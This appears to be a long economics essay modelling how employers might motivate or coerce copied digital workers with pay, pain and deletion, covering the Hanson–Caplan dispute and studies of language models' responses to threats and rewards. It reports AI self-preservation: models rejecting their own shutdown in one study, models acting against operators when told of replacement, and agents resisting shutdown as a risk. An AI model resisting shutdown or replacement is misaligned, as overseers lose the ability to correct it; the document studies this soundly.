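In every row, the employer pushes the worker until the job is exactly as bad as deletion. The efficient chance of success is 0.75, so the employer demands too much effort in the last three rows. Real limits on pain would restrict how far the employer could push, and so would giving the worker an exit. If a worker whose D is 5 could choose deletion after failing, the beating could harm the worker by at most 5, and the chance of success would fall to 0.8.

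#### What happens when labour is no longer scarce

Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume that there are fewer workers than employers. Copying workers would end this scarcity, which would worsen workers' alternatives and lower the value of what they produce. Worse alternatives increase coercion and less valuable output reduces it, so copying would increase coercion only if the first effect is larger.

Suppose that, in the earlier market example, copying lowers the value of success from 6 to 4. If it also lowers the worker's outside option from 3 to 0, the employer increases its guns from 0.62 to 0.71, and the worker's payoff falls from 2.38 to −0.71. If the outside option instead starts at 2 and falls to 1, the employer uses less coercion, reducing its guns from 0.71 to 0.62, but the worker's payoff still falls, from 1.29 to 0.38.

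Copying also lets one employer spread the cost of control over many workers. In the running example, an employer with one worker buys 0.9 units of guns. If the same guns work on every copy, an employer with six copies buys 5 units, enough to bring every copy's pay down to zero. This effect may be larger than the other two, because a security system for software costs little more to run on a thousand copies than on one.

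### When the threat of deletion is enough

In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, a caught shirker has to lose at least e/q, or 8 in the example, to deter shirking. An employer who deletes shirkers can threaten workers with the loss of the value of their lives instead of the loss of a job rent.

Suppose existing is worth x per year to the worker, before counting pay and effort, and workers who leave for other reasons also face deletion. The no-shirking condition is then that the wage plus x is at least 5.6. If x is 0, the employer has to pay the full 5.6, or combine a lower wage with pain. If x is 2, the employer has to pay 3.6. If x is 5.6 or more, the worker makes the effort with no pay and no pain.

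The threat no longer depends on unemployment, because a deleted worker cannot take another job even when jobs are plentiful. A firm that hires more people therefore does not weaken discipline at other firms, whereas in the original model it does.

Cheap replacement also weakens one argument for pain. In the earlier example, a replacement cost 27, and dismissing unlucky workers cost the employer 2.7 per year. If a replacement costs 1, dismissing them costs only 0.1 per year.

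### How four kinds of worker would respond

#### A worker who fears deletion

If D is large, the employer can get acceptance and effort without paying anything, and it seldom has to delete anyone. Shulman expects emulations who care about their own survival to try to escape, but this helps them bargain only if escape is very likely to succeed. If D is 100 and a refuser escapes 90% of the time, the outside option is −10, which is still low enough for the employer to rely on pain alone. The employer has to pay only if more than 95% of escapes succeed.

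The main weakness of threatening deletion is that the punishment cannot be made any worse. A worker who expects deletion for a minor failure faces no greater punishment for sabotaging the computer.

#### A worker who regards surviving copies as itself

Shulman calls a group of related emulations a "superorganism" if its members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. They could be willing out of loyalty, like a soldier who would die for a country, or because of how they view personal identity. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, which a copy could provide. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives having their body destroyed and an identical copy built elsewhere, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. The question did not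 cover copies that exist side by side, as the members of a superorganism do.

Hao and Ho (2026) provide some evidence on how ideas of the self affect a model's response to deletion. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, they trained five language models on short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to, with no preferences or value judgments in them. They then asked each model whether it would approve a plan to shut it down, delete its parameters and hand its work to a substitute.

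| What the model learned to identify with | Approves if the substitute is identical | Approves if the substitute is unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no training) | 47% | 58% |
| Its weights (the numbers that define the model) | 74% | 18% |
| Its model family | 74% | 28% |
| Its goal | 95% | 52% |
| Its preferences | 84% | 13% |
| The process now running | 11% | 5% |

These are answers to hypothetical questions, and Hao and Ho did not test whether the models would act on them. Still, the answers suggest that D depends heavily on what the worker counts as itself, and that an employer could change D by training the worker.

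Threatening to delete one copy will not motivate a worker who regards the other copies as itself. Threatening to delete all of them might, but the employer would then lose every trained copy, so R rises with D. Pain still motivates the worker if it minds pain in this copy. But if the worker can choose deletion over pain, the employer has to rely on pay.

Willingness to be deleted is also different from willingness to work. A superorganism's members need no incentive because they share its aims. In the running example, a worker that values success at 10 for its own sake will make the effort without pay or threats. A worker that values success at 6 still needs an added gap of 4 between its payoffs for success and failure, even if it accepts deletion.

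Hanson doubts that employers need such deep loyalty. In the Overcoming Bias post, he argues that property rights, contracts and trade would give most of the same gains, and that keeping values identical across many copies has drawbacks. Copies that specialise in different tasks may be hard to merge again, and a generalist copy may be worse at each task than a specialist. If Hanson is right, many copied workers would have interests of their own, and their employers would still have to motivate them.

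#### A worker due for deletion anyway

Shulman describes an employer who saves an emulation when it is rested and alert, starts a copy for each short task, and deletes the copy when the task is done. This would use up enormous numbers of copies, and it might multiply productivity severalfold for tasks that take under an hour. Hanson likewise tells MIT IDE that most emulations would last only a few hours before they "end or retire."

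If the employer will delete the worker whether it succeeds or fails, deletion lowers both payoffs equally and gives the worker no incentive to make an effort. The employer can threaten to delete it sooner if it shirks, but the worker would lose only the time it has left. Suppose that effort lowers the worker's payoff by 4 per hour, existing raises it by 12 per hour, and a supervisor catches shirkers at a rate of 0.5 per hour. The worker will stop making an effort about 49 minutes before its scheduled deletion, so a copy made for a half-hour task will shirk from the start.

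The worker's fear does not help the employer get the worker to accept the task either, because a worker that refuses loses at most half an hour of life. So an employer that routinely deletes workers cannot also rely on deletion as a threat.

Pain could still motivate such a worker if the employer blocked the exit. Pay is less useful because the worker has no time to spend it, though money that goes to the original or to other copies might motivate the worker.

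The employer could also offer survival as a reward. If retirement at a slow speed is worth 100 more to the worker than deletion, then promising it to one in ten successful workers creates the gap of 10. But the employer saves money by breaking the promise once the work is done, and the copies it cheats cannot warn later ones.

#### A worker with a saved backup

A backup always lowers R, but it lowers D only if the worker regards the backup as itself. The models that Hao and Ho trained to identify with the running process did not regard a backup as themselves, and they mostly rejected deletion even though an identical copy would continue.

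A worker who does regard the backup as itself loses only its memories since the last save when it is deleted. Shulman compares this to waking up with no memory of the night before. If the worker counts each forgotten hour as a loss of 2, deletion four hours after the last save is a loss of 8, just enough to deter shirking in the dismissal example. If the employer saved every hour, the worker would lose at most 2, which is too little to deter it.

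The employer also loses more when the save is older, because the replacement has more to relearn. If each hour of learning is worth 3 to the employer, and restarting the worker adds no further loss, R/D is 1.5 whether the save is one hour old or ten. Saving less often therefore allows a larger threat but does not reduce the employer's loss per unit of threat.

Restoring a backup can make other threats less believable. In Xu Lee's model of repeated work, the employer carries out a punishment even when doing so lowers its own payoff, because the worker would otherwise stop taking its threats seriously. A worker restored from before a failure will not remember whether the employer punished it, so the employer gains nothing by punishing. A worker who understands this has no reason to fear any punishment that would lower the employer's payoff. A public record of what happened to earlier copies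 would make the threats believable again.

### Selection without fear

An employer can improve a workforce by deleting poor performers even if none of the workers care about being deleted. Shulman imagines training thousands or millions of copies in different ways, using the best performers as the template for the next generation, and "deleting the rest" to free up computing power. This is selection, which works by changing which workers exist rather than by giving a worker an incentive to act differently.

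Suppose half of a large workforce succeeds at 90% of tasks and the other half at 50%, and that threats do not affect either group. After each task, the employer replaces every worker who failed with a copy of one who succeeded. The better workers make up 64% of the workforce after one round and 95% after five.

With both incentives and selection, the employer deletes workers who fail, but the two are easy to tell apart in an experiment. An incentive works only on workers who know the rule, and it can work immediately. Selection takes several rounds and works even if the employer keeps the rule secret.

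Selection also works only if workers differ from one another. Shapiro and Stiglitz call identical workers the strongest assumption in their model, but it would be nearly true of copies of a single saved worker. If one copy shirks because the threat is too weak, its replacement will shirk too.

Selection can also change how much workers fear deletion. If workers know that failure leads to deletion, the ones who dread it will work hard and succeed more often, so the employer will copy them more. With the same success rates as before, the share of workers who dread deletion would rise from 50% to 95% after five rounds. An employer that uses short-lived copies would instead select workers who accept deletion, since they are more useful to it. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the employer gains more from the threat of deletion or from being able to delete workers without resistance.

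The table sets out what each model predicts for a worker with no savings, using the numbers in the running examples.

| Model | What drives punishment | If the worker dreads deletion | If the worker does not mind deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited liability | The worker has no money for fines | An employer limited to pay still offers 10 for success and 0 for failure | The same |
| Chwe's model | The worker has bad alternatives | Pain alone once D reaches 5, though a worker who can exit after failing must be paid unless D is at least 10 | Pay of 5 for success and a beating worth 5 for failure, or no demand for effort |
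| Costly punishment | Punishing costs less than rewarding | Pain or occasional deletion, whichever costs the employer less per unit | Deletion is useless, and the employer adds pain to pay only if λ is below 9 |
| Coercion | The employer can cheaply make refusal worse | Deleting refusers replaces guns, pay falls to zero, and the employer demands more effort | The employer has to buy other guns |
| Dismissal | Losing the job costs the worker less than e/q | The threat of deletion is enough, with no pay and no pain | A job rent, pain or both must supply the loss of e/q |

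## The dispute between Hanson and Caplan over copied workers

In 2016, Robin Hanson published *The Age of Em*, which describes an economy where emulations, or "ems", do almost all the work for little more than the cost of running them. Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, reviewed the book and complained that it made the lives of ems sound too pleasant. He asked why their creators wouldn't motivate them with hunger, pain and sudden death. The two economists argued about this on their blogs over the following weeks. Neither wrote a formal model, but most of their claims are about quantities that appear in the models of pain and coercion.

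### Caplan's argument

Caplan expects most ems to be "effectively slaves with little human personality", and gives five reasons:

1. Most people would not see ems as human, and neither would the law. People feel little sympathy for non-humans because empathy evolved mainly to help humans cooperate with each other.
2. Humans would at first choose which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies wake up in. Without moral or legal barriers, creators would follow their own interests, and slavery would be one of their options.
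3. Apart from those barriers, the only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is imperfect information about their ability, especially if the owner can choose docile people to copy.
4. Copying removes this ignorance. An owner could start a few dozen copies, give them "life-or-death incentives to excel", and then threaten all the copies with terrible pain if they fall short of what the trial showed.
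5. Humans would keep control, because treating ems well would cost more as their economy grew, and docile ems would be unlikely to rebel.

Caplan doubts that ems would be conscious, and if they aren't, he thinks the outcome would be great for humanity. His predictions about owners don't depend on whether ems are conscious, because the incentive constraint requires only that workers act to avoid the penalty.

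Caplan's argument that copied workers would be docile, to the extent that it succeeds, weakens his argument that they would be terrorised. A worker who cares enough about success for its own sake needs no threat, so an owner who can find and copy such people has little use for pain.

### Sympathy, law and docility

In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson responds to the question of sympathy by arguing that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either see ems as human and expect decent treatment, or be murder victims. In *The Future of Slavery*, he adds that those who volunteered would be high earners at the peak of their careers, living in a world that forbids slavery.

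This shows what the volunteers would expect, but it doesn't bind whoever holds the files later. Hanson admits that attitudes could change. He also points out that if the law allowed slavery, copies of a single productive slave could fill a whole slave sector.

The models cannot predict who will feel sympathy for ems, but they suggest that an individual owner's sympathy would protect ems only weakly. In Xu Lee's model, even someone who counts 80% of the worker's suffering as their own may choose punishment. Laws that let ems leave or own property would protect them better. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model supports Caplan's second premise, because a creator who controls where a copy wakes up also controls its outside option. However, Hanson and Caplan are both guessing about what the law would allow.

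Hanson and Caplan are also guessing about docility. In *Oarsman Pay Parable*, Hanson objects that a trait can help in one way without being an advantage overall. Tall workers can reach high shelves, for example, but short ones fit into small tunnels. He says the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots. Psychologists class docility as part of passivity, which is associated with neuroticism, and neurotic people are less productive. But Hanson found no data on docility among slaves, and the traits that make a free employee productive may differ from those that make a captive profitable.

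### What trial copies would reveal

Caplan explains his third premise with an example. If slave owners threaten to execute everyone whose output falls below the 90th percentile, they have to kill nine slaves in ten. An owner who knew what each slave could do would set each one an achievable target and rarely have to punish anyone.

In the models, knowing workers' abilities makes punishment cheaper. In the earlier case where a quarter of the workers lack the necessary skill, trial copies would raise the limit on λ from 4 to 9 but no further, because a diligent copy still fails one time in ten through bad luck.

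Hanson's parable is about a boss who wants oarsmen to row hard. If the boss can watch each man, either whipping or fining the slackers would work. If he sees only when the ship arrives, he has to punish or reward the whole crew together. Suppose 40 rowers can raise the chance of arriving on time from 0.5 to 0.9, with each adding one percentage point. If each man will row hard only when he expects to gain at least 4 by it, the gap between his payoffs for arriving on time and arriving late has to be 400. A gap of 10 would be enough if his effort alone raised the chance from 0.5 to 0.9. The boss could use trial copies to learn how hard each man can row, but not which of them slacked on this voyage.

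Hanson also argues that most of the information that workers have and bosses lack is about the job at hand. A ship's captain, for example, has to use news of weather and pirates to choose a route, or decide whether to wait in port for more cargo. Copies of the same person would also come to differ through training and experience. Hanson concludes that an employer must pay such workers extra, an "information rent".

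That conclusion doesn't follow if the employer can use pain, because employers in Chwe's model use pain to recover rents. In the earlier case where effort raises the chance of success only to 0.7, the rent under pay alone is 10 instead of 5, so the employer has more to gain from pain. But diligent workers also fail more often, so punishing is cheaper only when λ is below about 2.3. Hidden information therefore protects workers only if punishing them is expensive enough. Caplan is also wrong that ignorance of ability is the only selfish reason for restraint, because the cost of punishing is another, even when the owner knows what everyone can do.

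Caplan could extend the copying idea by suggesting that an owner save the worker along with the situation it faced, run it twenty times, and compare the decisions. If nineteen copies chose well and one chose badly, that one was probably careless. This works only for jobs that can be simulated entirely on a computer, and it multiplies the computing costs. It also fails if all the copies shirk. Trial copies might work less hard if they cared about the later copies who would have to match their results. The owner could make them compete, but copies loyal to each other could agree not to compete.

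### Whether fear spoils the work

Hanson also replies that punishment has drawbacks, because resentful workers look for hidden ways to hurt the business and stress makes it harder to think. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, he writes that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine and physical work. He thinks the best analogy for ems is the few hundred most productive people alive today, who are not motivated by pain.

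Caplan rejects this evidence because it comes almost entirely from workers who can quit. His counterexample is the Soviet nuclear scientists, who did very complex work for a regime that could execute them. Hanson replies that Caplan concedes Soviet and Nazi slaves were normally unproductive.

The running example shows why both kinds of evidence can be accurate. Suppose fear lowers a diligent worker's chance of success, and beatings cost the employer nothing. An employer who uses only pay keeps 18.

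| Chance of success under threat | Employer keeps if the worker can refuse (outside option 0) | Employer keeps if the worker cannot refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22.5 | 27 |
| 0.8 | 18.7 | 24 |
| 0.7 | 14 | 21 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 18 |

If the worker can refuse, the employer does better with pay alone once fear lowers the chance of success below about 0.78. If the worker can't refuse, threats remain more profitable until the chance falls to 0.6. At 0.6, the captive produces a third less than a well-paid worker, but the owner does just as well. So the low productivity of slaves does not show that slavery was unprofitable, and the success of free workers is little evidence about captives. Settling the dispute would require knowing how much fear lowers the quality of an em's work, which neither Hanson nor Caplan can measure.

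Sabotage could also outweigh the savings from beatings. If mistreatment led one worker in a hundred to do hidden damage worth 500, the damage would cost the employer an average of 5 per task, more than the 4.5 that beatings save when the worker's outside option is 0. But workers in these models care only about their own payoffs and never act out of resentment. Hanson assumes that ems would be resentful, while Caplan assumes that owners could select ems who aren't.

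Hanson also cites the history of slavery. Owners beat artisans, household slaves and city slaves less than field slaves, and they paid these groups more and sometimes let them buy their freedom. Dari-Mattiacci and Fenoaltea explain this pattern in different ways, so the pattern supports Hanson's link between complex work and better treatment but doesn't show what causes that link. Caplan can accept the pattern, since he agrees that poor information restrains owners.

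*Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016), a blog post, objects that some of Hanson's historical statements are wrong and others contestable, beginning with his claim that slaves were usually a minority of the population. That claim matters little for ems, because copying would remove the limits on the supply of slaves.

### Debt instead of the whip

Hanson points out that an owner can let a slave make most decisions and keep part of the income, or live freely and pay off a debt, rather than direct every action under threat of pain. The owner would then use pain only in rare cases. Hanson expects close control to be efficient for only a few em jobs. In most jobs, he thinks ordinary debt would work about as well as slavery, since slavery hurts motivation.

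The models support this for long-lived workers who are free to refuse. A worker with no savings can't promise a fixed payment for each task, because a failure brings in nothing. But over 100 tasks, luck mostly averages out. A diligent worker in the running example produces about 2,700 in total and almost never less than 2,400. If the worker owes 2,200 and keeps the rest, it will work diligently and end up about 100 ahead after subtracting 400 for effort. The owner gets 22 per task without watching anyone, compared with 22.5 from combining pay and beatings.

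The case for debt is less convincing when the workers are captives. An owner who can make a worker work for nothing keeps 27 per task, as long as beating the worker costs the owner nothing and doesn't spoil the work. A copy that exists for only one task also can't average out its luck over many tasks.

### Whether low wages leave enough to pay for coercion

A commenter on *The Future of Slavery* made a different argument against em slavery. If free ems earn only 0.1% more than they cost to run, enslaving them saves an owner at most 0.1%. Suppose an em costs 1,000 to run and a free one earns 1,001. Spending 1 on monitoring and punishment cancels the saving, as does a 0.1% fall in output. Slavery would also be unprofitable if a few customers preferred goods made by free workers. This is the limiting case of Domar's argument about scarce labour, since copying makes labour as abundant as it can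 be.

The argument assumes that free ems will work hard for a wage that barely covers their running costs, which may be false if effort is hidden. In the Shapiro and Stiglitz example, the employer has to pay 5.6 more than the flow value of unemployment no matter how many applicants are waiting, and coercion could save some or all of that premium. Free workers also need supervisors, so coercion adds only the cost of guarding and punishing.

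The argument works better for ems who would be deleted if they lost their jobs and who dread deletion. They would already work hard for a subsistence wage, so an owner would gain almost nothing by threatening them with pain. Low wages would protect these ems from painful punishment only because losing the job is already such a terrible threat.

The reader also objected that an owner could raise one em under very harsh punishment and then copy it. The copies would remember the punishment and fear more of it, and the cost of creating that fear would be spread over all of them. A commenter on *Oarsman Pay Parable* asked why owners would use torture at all when they could copy whichever ems do best in each job.

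### Threats and rewards for language models

Nobody has built an em, but companies already run many copies of language models. According to MediaPost's *Google's Brin Claims AI Works Better When Threatened*, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said on a podcast that models tend to do better when threatened with violence. Tests have found little support for his claim.

The effects of wording are often erratic. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found that politeness sometimes improved a model's answers and sometimes made them worse. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) reports that adding a fixed emotional opening usually changed average accuracy only slightly, and that the effect depended on the task, the model and the emotion.

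Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) tested threats and rewards more directly in *Motivation in Large Language Models*. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 1,300 small tasks. Before each task, they added a sentence such as a promise of $1,000, a threat of punishment, or a statement that trying was pointless.

When models chose between two tasks, they picked the one with the $1,000 reward 81% of the time on average, the one with the threat 62% of the time, and the "pointless" one 12.5% of the time. Threats and rewards also raised the models' reported motivation but did not reliably improve their work. Telling models that a task was futile or meaningless made their work worse. The threat of losing money had more effect than the promise of gaining it in every model except Llama. GPT-4o graded all the answers, including its own, so small differences in quality are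 hard to trust.

In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on eight tasks with correct answers, such as adding numbers and solving small Sudoku puzzles. They ran each task 20 times per model. Average accuracy was 68.1% when they told the model there was no pay and 68.6% when they promised it $0.50 per correct answer. Telling the model that it was a human participant made no difference either.

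Belotti and colleagues' experiment can't show that language models always make their maximum effort, as they conclude. Models already got at least 90% on four of the eight tasks, which left little room for improvement, and the researchers asked for the most accurate answer possible in every prompt.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, show that models can do better work when asked. They first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries, and used the choices to rank the outcomes by each model's preferences. The rankings predicted 94% of choices not used to build them. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. Some prompts said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work was judged the best. A panel of other models compared pairs of results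 without seeing the prompts.

| First prompt compared with the second | How often judges preferred the first result |
|---|---|
| Success funds an outcome the model ranks high, compared with one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| The prompt urges the model to do well, compared with no urging | 76.8% |
| The model is "world-class", compared with "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Success funds a harmful cause, compared with no cause | 40.5% |

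Only the first result is statistically indistinguishable from 50%. In the models of pay and pain, a worker tries harder if success brings something it prefers. These language models had consistent preferences and could do better work, but offering them outcomes they preferred did not improve their work. However, the outcomes concerned other people, not the model's own pay, pain or survival. The last row bears on Hanson's worry about sabotage, since the language models did worse work for causes that their training had probably taught them to reject.

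These effects may be weak partly because nobody delivered the money or carried out the threats. A human worker would also ignore a promise they knew was empty. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) suggests that statements such as "you are graded on accuracy" have no effect unless the task's actual rewards change as well. The test in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) is therefore more relevant. It varies the share of a team's reward that each model keeps and checks whether effort changes as economic theory predicts.

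Even a strong response to threats would not be evidence of suffering, because models learn from human writing, in which people take urgent requests seriously, and could reproduce that pattern without feeling anything. A model that ignored threats might still be able to suffer. Nahum and colleagues make no claim about inner experience. In some safety tests, models told that they would be replaced have acted against their operators, but this behaviour is not evidence of feeling either.

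### Can pay and penalties motivate AI agents?

Legal scholars and economists have asked the same question about AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) doubts that the usual incentives will work. Bonuses and fines rely on self-interest, and AI agents may not care about money or freedom. An agent may also fail because it can't do the task, which no incentive can fix. Monitoring is difficult when agents work faster than people can check, and using other AI agents as monitors carries the same risks.

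Developers could try to give agents self-interest, but Kolt warns that this may backfire. An agent that cares about its own money has a conflict of interest with its user, and one that values its freedom has a reason to resist being shut down. Similarly, if a deletable worker has more to lose from deletion, the threat of deletion is more effective, but the worker also has more reason to resist it.

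*How to Count AIs* (2026) takes the opposite view. It argues that penalties can influence any agent that has goals, provided the agent knows about them and they affect its chances of success. An agent that wants only to finish a project would still avoid a fine that used up the project's budget. This is a good answer to the claim that fines work only on agents that value money for its own sake. The paper also argues that training builds responses to incentives into a model. But training can change behaviour without the model anticipating a reward or penalty, so, as with selection among ems, the resulting behaviour is not evidence that a later threat will work.

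Fines can influence AI agents only if the agents have something to lose. This is the problem of limited liability, since an employer can fine only workers who own something. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) discusses an argument by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein that giving AI systems property rights would make it possible to deter them. The paper suggests a modern version of the Roman *peculium*, a fund that limited an owner's liability, in which agents would have to hold capital or insurance against the damage they might cause. It also notes that AI agents lack the stable, hard-to-replace identities that make it difficult for humans to escape sanctions, so an agent that can abandon its identity can also escape its debts.

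*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) treats a long-lived personal AI agent as an employee and uses the continuation of its identity as one of the incentives. The framework also has to limit self-preservation, for the reason Kolt gives.

A simpler approach is to give the incentives to the company that supplies the agent. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) assumes that an agent maximises payment minus the cost of doing the task, partly because its provider does. If the agent economises on computing to save its provider money, the user has an ordinary moral hazard problem with a company. The company can pay fines, so in these models the user would have no reason to use pain even if the agent could feel it.
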